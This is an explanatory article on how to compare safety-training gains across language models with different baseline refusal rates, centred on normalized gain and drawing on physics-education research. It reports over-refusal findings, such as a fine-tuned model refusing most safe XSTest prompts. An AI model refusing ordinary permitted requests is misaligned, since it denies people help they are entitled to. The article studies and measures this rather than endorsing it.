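# Comparing safety-training gains across models with different baseline refusal rates: normalized gain and its limits

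## The problem: safety gains from unequal starting points

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt most of what their users ask. They should not help with some requests, such as those for instructions for a weapon, software for spying on a partner, or a plan for harassing someone. Developers therefore give their models safety training, which is further training meant to make a model handle such requests without contributing to the harm. They measure the result with a safety evaluation, a test scored as a percentage. Comparing two trainings by how far each one raised the score can be misleading when the models started from different scores.

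Comparing gains in percentage points is misleading when the models started from different refusal rates. A rise from 40% to 70% is 30 points and a rise from 96% to 99% is 3 points, but this doesn't show that the first model's training was ten times as good, or that it was better at all.

### How a safety evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a fixed list of harmful prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which later studies still use, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, including self-harm, fraud and harassment. The topics are equal in size because earlier lists had far more prompts about fraud than about self-harm, and a score on an unbalanced list mostly reflects its largest topics. Evaluators send each prompt to the model, and a grader labels the response safe or unsafe. The grader is usually another language model, since human grading is slow and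 expensive. Xie and colleagues compared candidate graders with more than 7,000 human judgments and found that a small model trained on such judgments agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

A model's pass rate, p, is the share of prompts it handles safely. Its failure rate, q, is the remaining share, 1 − p. A model that handles 320 of 400 prompts safely has a pass rate of 80% and a failure rate of 20%.

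The percentage depends on the grader's rule as well as on the model. Under the SORRY-Bench rule, a response fails if it contains substantial content that directly assists the unsafe request and passes otherwise, whether it opens with an apology or with "Sure". Some developers grade more strictly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published in September 2026, describes a case in which the model declined to name a drug dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. The grader flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

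A model's pass rate also depends on the test. With Anthropic's extra production safeguards switched off, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single harmful requests. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent, and 85.71% of harmful tasks when it operated a computer. A claim about how safe a model is therefore has to specify the test.

### Refusing, answering safely, and refusing too much

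The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Many researchers use it as the pass rate on harmful prompts, but this is an approximation because a model can also answer safely without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless question, a general answer without operational detail where the topic is restricted, and a refusal that points to a safer alternative. A refusal rate would count the general answer as a failure, even though it is safe. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm.

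A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving a harmful response. For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had two annotators read 300 responses from Arabic-capable models. Of the responses to harmful prompts, 44 did not effectively refuse. The annotators judged 25 of these harmful, 9 partial refusals that let some content through, 6 confused or irrelevant, and 4 safe redirections. At least 10 of the 44, the last two groups, were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When one grader judged whether responses were harmful and another judged whether they complied, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates.

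Over-refusal is the opposite fault, declining a harmless request. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts, so training that makes a model refuse more of everything looks successful when tested only on those prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that only sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

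### Why models start from different places

Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, such as a well-phrased refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Older methods reward a correct refusal. Yuan and colleagues instead multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low.

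A model's baseline, p0, is its pass rate before the safety training under study, and p1 is its pass rate afterwards. If the model is a released chatbot, its baseline already reflects any safety training its developer did.

The safety behavior that models inherit from their developers varies a great deal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) included models as their developers had released them, and one of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the prompts in a harmful-request benchmark. On a different test, the five recent Claude models in Anthropic's system card gave harmless responses to between 94.67% and 97.09% of harmful requests. Developers rarely disclose their safety data, so outsiders have trouble explaining why baselines differ.

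Model size may partly explain the unequal starting points. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), before the new training, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed on 20.1% of the adversarial prompts in a test called WildJailbreak, and one with 8 billion failed on 11.5%, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

Language also affects baseline refusal rates. Zbib and colleagues tested five models on harmful prompts, mostly in standard Arabic, and the models refused between 69.9% and 86.2% of them. On a separate, smaller set of prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters, the model with the 69.9% baseline refused only 30%. The grader could account for part of that drop, because its labels matched human labels on only 77.5% of the Arabizi responses that annotators checked.

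A single model can have two baselines. On claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation) includes safety guidance, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 99.53% instead of 94.67%.

### Three models and their raw gains

Evaluators test three invented models, A, B and C, on the same 400 harmful prompts before and after each model's safety training.

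| Model | Pass rate before (p0) | Pass rate after (p1) | Failures before, of 400 | Failures after, of 400 | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 240 | 120 | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 90% | 80 | 40 | 10 points |
| C | 96% | 99% | 16 | 4 | 3 points |

The last column is the raw gain, p1 − p0, in percentage points. By this measure, A's training was easily the best of the three and C's was the worst.

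But C began with 16 failures. If its training had fixed every one of them, C would have gained 4 points. No method, however good, could have given C a gain of 30 points, or B a gain of more than 20. The distance between a model's baseline and the highest score attainable on the test is its headroom, and here A had 60 points of it, B had 20 and C had 4. A ranking by raw gain is therefore, to a large extent, a ranking by headroom. (Scores that crowd against the maximum also cause a separate difficulty, the ceiling effect, in which real differences disappear.)

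Real results show the same pattern. After Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned their five Arabic-capable models, all five refused between 90.0% and 92.8% of the harmful prompts. The raw gains were 6.1 percentage points for ALLaM, 13.2 for Llama, 15.3 for Fanar, and 21.7 and 22.5 for two versions of Qwen. The lower a model's baseline, the more it gained. The final rates are close partly because the researchers chose, from the settings they tried for each model, the one that reached 90% with the fewest refusals of harmless prompts. When all the models finish at about the same refusal rate, the raw gain mainly reflects how low each one started.

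The two models in *Self-Mined Hardness* are a less clear case. Much the same training cut the smaller model's failure rate from 20.1% to about 1%, a gain of 19 points, and the larger model's from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, a gain of roughly 9. The larger model could have gained at most 11.5 points, so the gap in raw gain exaggerates the difference in the training's effect. But the smaller model ended with a lower failure rate, so its higher starting rate can't fully explain its larger gain. After training, it also refused 90–94% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, compared with 74–84% for the larger model, so some of its extra gain may come only from a greater tendency to refuse.

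Comparisons between successive products run into the same limit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests where Haiku 4.5 had refused 66.6%, a raw gain of 17.7 points. On a test of the same kind, Anthropic's larger Claude Mythos 5 already refused 90.7%. Its successor could have gained 9.3 points at the very most. (The gain between two Haiku versions also reflects everything else that Anthropic changed, so it is a poor measure of safety training alone.)

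### What "gained most" can mean

People who ask which model gained most may want to know how safe each model now is, how much harm the training averted, or how effective the training method is. The models can rank differently on each of these, so the answer depends on which one the person means.

A model's current safety depends on p1, not on its baseline. C is the safest at 99%, followed by B at 90% and A at 70%. C was safer before its training than A was after. Someone choosing a model to deploy can ignore the gains, but they should check the pass rate with the system prompt and safeguards they will use. They should also look at the failures, because a pass rate counts a mildly unsafe response the same as a dangerous one. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with extra training on ordinary instructions still refused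 many harmful prompts, but one of them answered others with death threats and sexual insults, which the original model had not done.

Raw gain is a sensible measure of harm averted, and the objection about headroom doesn't apply here. If each model receives 1,000 harmful requests, the training prevents 300 unsafe responses from A, 100 from B and 30 from C. Preventing an unsafe response is worth the same whether the model started at 40% or at 96%. Differences in traffic can change this ranking. If A receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and C receives 20,000, C's 3-point gain prevents 600 unsafe responses a day, while A's 30-point gain prevents 300. A gain on the test list is also only a rough guide to the gain in use, because a list with ten prompts per topic doesn't mirror what users send.

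Safety training can also reduce harm by making the remaining failures less severe, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Yuan and colleagues graded the unsafe responses that two OpenAI models gave to prompts about biological risks. Of the unsafe responses from o3, which was trained to refuse, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, which had newer safety training. These results illustrate the point, though the two models differ in much besides safety training.

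The hard question is how effective the method was, because that depends on whether A would have gained more or less than 30 points with C's training. The table doesn't show this, since each raw gain reflects both the quality of the training and the difficulty of the failures it had to fix. A's 240 failures probably included many blatant requests that any competent training would have dealt with, while C's 16 may have been difficult cases that earlier training had missed. If so, C's 3 points were the greater achievement. But a strong model's last failures can also be concentrated in one neglected topic, where a small amount of well-aimed data might remove them. For example, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it, on single harmful requests, and the company traced most of the gap to illegal substances.

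The cleanest way to compare two safety-training methods would be to apply both to copies of the same model. Where nobody has done that, the comparison needs to correct for the models' different starting points. Any such correction assumes something about how much harder it becomes to gain another percentage point as the pass rate rises. The simplest correction, normalized gain, divides the raw gain by the failure rate before training, which gives the share of the initial failures that the training removed.

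## Normalized gain: definition, origin and underlying assumption

Normalized gain, written g, is a model's raw gain divided by the largest raw gain it could have made:

g = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

The failure rates give the same number. Whatever the pass rate gains, the failure rate loses, so p1 − p0 equals q0 − q1, and 1 − p0 is the initial failure rate, q0. Therefore

g = (q0 − q1) / q0 = 1 − q1/q0

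The normalized gain g is the relative reduction in failures. A g of 0 means the model fails the test as often as before, 0.5 means it fails half as often, and 1 means it no longer fails.

Model A's training removed 120 of its 240 failures, B's removed 40 of 80, and C's removed 12 of 16, so their normalized gains are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. A has the largest raw gain and C the smallest, but C has the largest normalized gain, and A and B have the same normalized gain although their raw gains differ by 20 points.

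### Origin in education research

Education researchers needed such a measure because classes, like models, start from different scores. In *Re: Normalized Gain* (2003), a post to mailing lists for science teachers, the physicist Richard Hake wrote that it was invented independently by Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1949, Frank Gery in 1972, and Hake himself in 1998. *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) reports that Gery proposed it as a "gap-closing measure" for studies of teaching methods. Hake guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide had appreciated its advantages before about 1998.

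Hake's own survey, *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998), made normalized gain standard in physics education. It covered 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who took a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion before and after the course. Fourteen of the courses relied on lectures, recipe-style labs and standard problem exams. The other 48 used "interactive engagement", in which students work through the ideas themselves and get immediate feedback from classmates and instructors. The average normalized gain was 0.23 in the traditional courses and 0.48 in the interactive ones. All the traditional courses had gains below 0.3, and none of the 62 courses reached 0.7.

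The classes' average pretest scores ranged from 18% to 71%, so Hake had to show that g compared them fairly. He checked how strongly each possible measure correlated with the pretest score. The correlation was −0.49 for raw gain, because classes that started low tended to gain more points, as models with low baselines do. It was +0.55 for the final score, because classes that started high tended to finish high, which Hake pointed out would happen even without teaching. For g it was only +0.02. He concluded that g could serve as a rough measure of a course's effectiveness across very different groups of students.

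Hake found the near-zero correlation in those 62 courses, and the formula does not guarantee it elsewhere. He had also asked instructors to send in their data, and he acknowledged that disappointing results often go unreported. Physics-education researchers still use g and dispute whether it is independent of the starting score, as *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) recounts.

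### The assumption behind the formula

Under one simple model of training, g is exactly the right measure. Suppose that training repairs each initial failure with the same probability, r, and leaves every pass intact. A share 1 − p0 of the prompts failed at first, and a share r of those now pass, so

p1 = p0 + (1 − p0)r

Solving for r gives (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0), which is g. g then estimates a property of the training alone, regardless of the baseline. In *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) apply the same equation to students. They call r the learning rate, meaning a learner's ability to acquire unfamiliar knowledge, and assume it is statistically independent of what the learner already knew.

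If the assumption holds, g also predicts how well each model's training would have worked on another model, which can't be predicted from the raw gains alone. C's training, with r = 0.75, would have taken A from 40% to 85% instead of 70%. A's training, with r = 0.50, would have taken C from 96% to 98% instead of 99%.

Researchers in two other fields reached the same formula by similar reasoning. To avoid counting insects that would have died without the spray, Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, subtracted the share of insects alive in a treated plot from the share alive in an untreated plot, then divided the difference by the untreated share. If 80% of insects survive without the spray and 40% survive with it, the spray killed half of those that would have lived. Replacing surviving insects with failed prompts gives 1 − q1/q0.

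Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, derived the formula to explain how people judge whether one thing causes another. Suppose background causes produce an effect with probability p0, and a candidate cause, acting independently of them, produces it with probability r. The effect then occurs with probability p0 + r − p0r, where subtracting p0r corrects for counting twice the cases in which both succeed. The candidate therefore raises the probability by r(1 − p0), and dividing this increase by 1 − p0 gives r, which Cheng called the candidate's causal power. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, identified this as a "noisy or" gate, a component of probabilistic networks that switches on if at least one of several unreliable causes succeeds.

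On a safety test, the background causes are whatever already made the model handle some of the prompts, and the candidate cause is the new training. Cheng's version shows that the formula requires the old and new causes to act independently, so a prompt the old model failed must be no harder for the new training than any other prompt. This is doubtful in safety testing, because the prompts a model still fails after earlier training may be the difficult ones.

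### When the remaining failures are the hardest

Suppose one training method, applied to both A and C, repairs 75% of failures on ordinary prompts but only 25% of failures on difficult ones. Of A's 240 failures, 192 are on ordinary prompts and 48 on difficult ones. The method repairs 144 and 12 of these, or 156 in total, so g is 0.65. C's earlier training already fixed its failures on ordinary prompts, so its 16 remaining failures are all on difficult ones. The method repairs 4 of them, so g is 0.25. g is more than twice as high for A, even though the method is the same, because dividing by the initial failure rate corrects for how few failures C had left but not for how hard they were to repair.

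If C's last failures were instead easy ones from a neglected topic, g would overstate how good its training was. In either case, g correctly gives the net share of failures that disappeared, but it does not measure the quality of the training.

The two models in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* offer a partial test, since they received much the same training. If every failure were equally easy to repair, their normalized gains (g) should be similar. The smaller model started with a pass rate of 79.9% on WildJailbreak and had a g of about 0.95, while the larger one started at 88.5% and had a g between 0.73 and 0.82. The larger model's lower g would be expected if its remaining failures were harder to repair. But each model was trained on prompts picked from its own pool, and the smaller model became more prone to refuse harmless requests, so the difference could have other causes.

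The derivation also requires that the model still pass every prompt it passed before training. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), a guide for physics instructors, cites research showing that students quite often lose points between the two tests. It was unclear from that research whether the students had lost understanding or had merely guessed well on the first test. A language model can likewise fail a prompt it used to handle, because the training changed its behavior or because its responses vary from one run to the next.

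If training repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the passes, then

g = r − b × p0/(1 − p0)

The fraction p0/(1 − p0) is 0.67 for A and 24 for C. If training breaks 1% of the prompts a model passed before, normalized gain therefore falls by less than 0.01 for A and by 0.24 for C. C failed 4 prompts after training, but training might have repaired all 16 of the original failures and broken 4 of the 384 prompts that C had passed before.

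### Normalized gain in safety reports

AI developers already report g under other names whenever they say that unsafe responses fell by some percentage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that changed how it responds to users in distress. The company estimated that undesired responses occurred "65% to 80% less often" after the update, which corresponds to a g of 0.65 to 0.80. It also published pass rates on its own tests and comparisons made by psychiatrists and psychologists, so three versions of g can be compared.

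| Area | Reduction in real conversations | Pass rate on OpenAI's test | g on that test | Reduction found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 0.89 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 0.61 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 50% to 97% | 0.94 | 42% |

For psychosis and mania, the relative reduction is 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the column. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures have a different baseline. OpenAI built its tests from conversations likely to draw undesired responses and had trained the updated model on these kinds of situations. A normalized gain measured on a deliberately hard test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

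OpenAI reported the reductions in real conversations without the underlying failure rates. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the first would spare far more users a bad response. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures.

Some AI researchers also use the name "normalized gain". *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests how much written instructions help AI agents complete tasks, uses it with the same formula. Its warning that g "can overstate small absolute gains near the ceiling" also applies to safety tests. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% has a g of 0.5, the same as A, which gained 30 points. *SkillsBench* therefore interprets g together with the raw gain.

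In safety research, *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Normalized Gain" for a different ratio. The paper studies which jailbreaks, meaning prompts built to get around a model's safety training, are most useful for defending a model. Its ratio measures how much of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice a method of choosing jailbreaks closes. If random choice gives a safety score of 0.4, the best choice gives 0.8 and the method gives 0.7, the result is 0.75. This number can't be compared with a g computed from pass rates.

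### Perfect baselines and losses

At a baseline of 100% the formula divides by zero, so g is undefined. This can happen often when evaluators compute g separately for many small groups of prompts. *SkillAudit* (2026), another study of instructions for AI agents, found that agents already passed every check without the instructions in 23.9% to 50.3% of scenarios, depending on the setup. The share tended to be higher for stronger models. Leaving these cases out of an average discards the ones where the model did best.

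Losses cause a different problem, because g can't rise above 1 but has no lower limit. A fall from 90% to 80% gives −1, and a fall from 99% to 90% gives −9. The value drops below −1 whenever the number of failures more than doubles. Gains and losses of the same size also don't cancel. A model that falls from 90% to 80% and then recovers to 90% has normalized gains of −1 and +0.5, which average −0.25 although it ended where it began. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* (2018), a study of physics students, warns that a few large negative outliers can significantly change the result in a small class.

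To fix this, Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed a measure, c, that equals g when the score rises. When the score falls, c divides the loss by the largest possible loss, which is the baseline itself. The fall from 90% to 80% then gives −0.11 instead of −1, and c always stays between −1 and 1. An unchanged score counts as 0, but *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes the rule as excluding anyone who scored 0% or 100% both times. Bao instead assigns 1 to a perfect score on both tests. For a model with perfect scores in many categories, this choice alone can change the average considerably.

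The formula for losses is the one that Cheng derived for causes that prevent an effect, and it gives the share of initial passes that training turned into failures. Normalized change therefore divides gains by initial failures and losses by initial passes. Near the ceiling, this makes gains count far more than losses, so a one-point rise from 98% gives +0.50, while a one-point fall gives −0.01. If a model starts at 98% in several categories and its scores move up or down by a point at random, the average c will be close to +0.25, which looks like real progress. According to McKagan and colleagues, Marx and Cummings considered it an advantage that gains weigh more than losses in such an average. This weighting is hard to defend in safety training, where a loss means unsafe responses to prompts that the model used to handle safely.

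### Averaging over categories

Safety tests usually cover several categories of harm, and an evaluator can combine the results into a single g in two ways. One is to average the pass rates and then compute g, which gives the gain of the averages. The other is to compute g for each category and then average the results, which gives the average of the gains. The two can differ greatly, as in this invented test with 200 prompts in each category.

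| Category | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Failures before | Failures after | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 60% | 100 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 90% | 99% | 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 70% | 79.5% | 120 | 82 | 0.32 |

The average of the two gains is 0.55, while the gain calculated from the average refusal rates is 0.32. The first figure weights the categories equally. The second weights each category by its initial failures, so fraud counts five times as much as self-harm, and it gives the share of all failures removed.

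Bao worked out what a difference between the average of the gains and the gain of the averages implies about a class. If the average of the gains is higher, students with low pretest scores improved no more than the others, and perhaps less. If it is lower, students with low pretest scores tended to improve more. In a real class of 105 students, the average of the gains was 0.364 and the gain of the averages was 0.435, a difference Bao traced partly to students with medium to high pretest scores who made no progress or scored lower on the posttest.

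Navarrete and colleagues showed that measurement error can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's true pass rate in some category is 90% both before and after training, so the true g is 0. If the first test happens to show 85%, g is +0.33, and if it happens to show 95%, g is −1. The two errors are equal in size, but the resulting gains average −0.33. Navarrete and colleagues proved that such errors push the average of the gains too low, while the gain of the averages approaches the true value as the number of students grows. This is a good reason to pool the prompts in a safety test before computing g.

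OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives pass rates for 13 categories of disallowed content before and after the same update, so both calculations can be done on real data. The gain of the averages is 0.52 and the average of the gains is 0.39. Nearly all of the difference comes from emotional reliance and mental health, the two categories with the lowest baselines and the largest gains. Without them, both methods give 0.29. A headline figure of 0.52 would be arithmetically correct but would give a poor idea of the update's effect on the other 11 categories. The pass rate for extremism, for example, fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a loss of less than one percentage point that gives a g of −0.12.

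Hake found that the gain of the averages and the average of the gains usually agreed to within 5% for classes of 20 or more students, but safety tests often have fewer than 20 categories, with widely spread baselines. Readers can't always tell which method researchers used. McKagan and colleagues found that physics researchers sometimes print the formula for the gain of the averages but compute the average of the gains.

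## Evidence on whether normalized gain is independent of the baseline

Normalized gain compares models fairly only if it doesn't depend on their baseline refusal rates. Hake found almost no correlation between normalized gain and pretest score across his 62 physics courses, but later studies of other courses have found positive, negative and zero correlations. Researchers have debated these results mostly in physics education, where they have thousands of students' scores from before and after teaching.

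### Cohen's d and the charge of bias

Outside physics, education researchers usually report a different measure, Cohen's d. It divides the raw gain by a standard deviation, s, which expresses how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average after − average before) / s

Here s combines the spread of scores before and after the course. If a class's average rises by 20 points and s is 20 points, d is 1.

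The two measures can give different comparisons of the same classes. Suppose one class goes from 30% to 50% and another from 50% to 70%, and s is 20 points in both. d is 1 for each class, but g is 0.29 for the first and 0.40 for the second, because the second class had less room to improve. If classes gain about the same number of points wherever they start, g will be higher for the ones that started higher.

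In *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018) computed normalized gain (g) and Cohen's d for 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 US institutions, using multiple-choice tests of basic concepts in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. The correlation between a course's average pretest score and its g was 0.43. For d, the correlation was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. They concluded that g is biased in favor of groups that start with higher scores, and advised researchers to stop using it.

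To check whether the bias could change a practical conclusion, they computed both measures separately for men and women in 43 courses. Men had the higher average pretest score in 41 of them. Men showed the larger effect in 33 courses by g, but in only 22, about half, by d. A department using g would have concluded that most of its courses widened the gap between men and women, but with d it would have seen no consistent pattern.

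A correlation with the baseline doesn't prove that g is biased, because students who know more at the start may learn more from a course. Nissen and colleagues themselves argue that g assumes high scorers will find it harder to gain, whereas education research has long found that past achievement predicts future achievement. But if well-prepared students do learn more, a good measure of learning should rise with the pretest score, and d's near-zero correlation with that score would count against d. To show that g is the faulty measure, researchers need separate evidence of how much the students learned. Nissen and colleagues cite one such study, in which Willoughby and Metz found that men in astronomy and biology courses gained more than women by g but not by any other measure, including exams and course grades.

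### Reasoning ability as the hidden cause

Physicists already had evidence that g could depend on the starting score. Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found a positive correlation between g and the average pretest score across 38 interactive classes with 2,948 students. The FCI, or Force Concept Inventory, is a 30-question test of ideas about force and motion. They also gave 65 students Anton Lawson's test of scientific reasoning. The students' gains correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their pretest scores.

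Coletta, Phillips and Steinert (2007), in *Interpreting force concept inventory scores*, explained how pretest scores and normalized gain (g) could rise together even if neither affects the other. Strong reasoners learn more in high school physics, so they start college physics with higher scores. They also learn more in the college course, so they have higher gains.

At both schools studied, the quarter of students with the highest reasoning scores had an average g above 0.6, and the quarter with the lowest had an average below 0.3. Coletta and colleagues also cite unpublished data from the physicist David Hestenes on 12,000 high school students, among whom the correlation between g and the pretest score was 0.00. This fits their explanation, since high school students are less likely to have learned mechanics already. *Predicting FCI gain with a nonverbal intelligence test*, by Semak, Dietz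 and colleagues, provides weaker evidence that reasoning predicts gains. After they accounted for students' gender, Lawson's test explained only a small additional part of the variation in gains.

Coletta and Steinert used the same explanation in 2020 to defend g against Nissen and colleagues. They attributed the apparent bias to omitted variable bias. Walsh, Stein and colleagues define this as the error that arises when an analysis leaves out a factor related to both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so attributes that factor's effect to the supposed cause. Here the supposed cause is the pretest score, the outcome is g and the omitted factor is reasoning ability. Coletta and Steinert gave five examples, one of which Nissen and colleagues had cited, in which they found no bias after analyzing the data carefully.

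The reply defends g as a description of how much students learned, but that doesn't make g a fair way to compare teaching methods. Coletta and Steinert advise researchers to interpret g together with scores on Lawson's test or the SAT, the American college admissions test, because students' abilities may affect a class's gain more than the teaching does. Coletta and colleagues had already warned that a class with a g of 0.6 was not necessarily better taught than one with a g of 0.3. Both sides therefore agree that comparing g between different groups of students can mislead, but disagree about why.

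Published studies don't settle whether normalized gain (g) depends on the baseline. McKagan and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Von Korff and colleagues found no correlation between pretest scores and g. But the courses in such a meta-analysis differ in both teaching and students, and either difference could hide a real dependence.

### One course over nine years

A cleaner test compares different groups of students in the same course. *Beyond normalized gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) did this with 4,409 pairs of scores from a mechanics course at one American university. Students who arrived ready for calculus usually took the course in the spring, and many of those who weren't ready took it in the fall, so spring classes had better-prepared students. The university taught the course in the same format in both semesters and assigned instructors more or less at random.

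If g or d measured teaching alone, it should have been about the same in spring and fall, but both were higher in the spring. Among individual students, the correlation between g and the pretest score was 0.43, the same as Nissen and colleagues had found among courses. Christman and colleagues concluded that neither measure could assess the teaching separately from the students, which is a serious problem for the proposal to replace g with d.

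Christman and colleagues also showed what has to be true for g to stay constant. Solving the formula for the final score gives

p1 = g + (1 − g) × p0

If normalized gain (g) is the same at every baseline, a graph of final scores against baselines is a straight line that ends at 100% for both. Models A and B both lie on the line for g = 0.5, where a baseline of 40% gives a final score of 70% and a baseline of 80% gives 90%. The real students' scores did not follow such a line. This table gives the average final scores that Christman and colleagues read from their graph, with the g that each implies.

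| Baseline | Average final score | g |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37% | 0.26 |
| 32% | 67% | 0.51 |
| 43.5% | 76% | 0.57 |

The same course produced a g of 0.26 or 0.57, depending on where the students started. g varies with the starting point in roughly this way when teaching multiplies every student's odds of a right answer by the same factor. Christman and colleagues know of no study that checked whether its data fitted the straight line before reporting g.

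Their results also allow a rough test of the omitted-variable defense. They fitted one equation that predicts the final score from the pretest score alone, and another that adds the student's percentile on a college admissions test in mathematics. The first equation gives a g of 0.29 at a baseline of 15% and 0.57 at a baseline of 43.5%. The second, for a student with the average mathematics percentile, gives 0.31 and 0.51. Mathematics scores therefore account for about a quarter of the rise. A more direct measure of reasoning ability might account for more, but these data don't support the claim that the dependence on the baseline disappears.

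g can also fall as the baseline rises. Dringoli, Kolosova and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of content sequencing on quantitative problem-solving*, taught a physics topic to more than 1,500 students through short online assignments. The average pretest score varied from 31% to 50% across the four assignments, but the average final score was always between 82% and 86%. If everyone finishes at about the same score, those who started lower must have removed a larger share of their errors, so g was higher for them. Dringoli and colleagues suspected that the pretest had not measured prior knowledge well. In the second year, 69 students had perfect pretest scores, up from 8 the year before, and the researchers thought that students had looked up the answers online.

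### Regression to the mean

An unreliable pretest can make gain appear related to the baseline when it isn't, because of regression to the mean. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the true value.

Suppose two language models both have a true pass rate of 90%, and safety training changes neither. On the first test, by chance, one scores 86% and the other 94%. On the second, both score 90%. The first model appears to have gained 4 points, for a g of 4/14, or 0.29, while the second appears to have lost 4 points, for a g of −4/6, or −0.67. An evaluator who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the training helped the model with the lower baseline and harmed the other.

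Errors of this size are not unusual on short tests. With 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 90%, about one test in four gives a result at least 4 points off. With 400 prompts, about one in a hundred does.

The false pattern arises because the evaluator uses the measured baseline twice, once to rank the models and once to compute their gains. A model that scores too low by chance looks weak and its gain looks too large, and the reverse happens when a model scores too high. Measurement error therefore pushes the correlation between gain and baseline downward, for raw gain as well as for g. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1924, and Navarrete and colleagues showed that measurement error alone produces a spurious correlation between g and the pretest score.

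Navarrete and colleagues offer this as a reason to keep using g, since a correlation with the pretest score may come from faulty measurement rather than a fault in g. But their argument applies only to negative correlations. Nissen and colleagues and Christman and colleagues both found positive correlations, so measurement error can't have produced them and may have made them look smaller.

Navarrete and colleagues prefer the gain of the averages because such errors tend to cancel out in it. But it gives a single number for all the models, so it can't show which of them gained more.

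Testing whether gains depend on the baseline requires a different method. In 1962 the medical statistician P. D. Oldham proposed comparing each gain with the average of the before and after scores, instead of with the before score alone. An example shows why this helps, using four models that each have a true pass rate of 90% before and after training, with each measured score off by 4 points in one direction or the other.

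| Model | Before | After | Raw gain | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 0 | 86% |
| 2 | 86% | 94% | +8 | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | −8 | 90% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% | 0 | 94% |

Although no model changed, the correlation between raw gain and the before score is −0.71. The correlation between raw gain and the average of the before and after scores is 0. An error that raises the before score also raises the average but lowers the gain, while an error that raises the after score raises both, so the two effects cancel.

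Oldham's method has limits for safety tests because it deals with raw gains, whereas g also has the baseline in its denominator. It also gives a negative correlation whenever training narrows the spread of pass rates, which happens easily when models finish near 100%. The five Arabic-capable models that Zbib and colleagues trained had baselines spanning 16 percentage points and final refusal rates spanning 3. Oldham's method would correctly show that the weaker models gained more points, but it would not show whether g depends on the baseline.

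Regression to the mean also affects developers who never compute a correlation. If a developer gives a model extra training on the harm categories with the lowest pass rates, the scores in those categories will tend to rise on the next test even if the training did nothing, because some of them were low by chance.

### What carries over to language models

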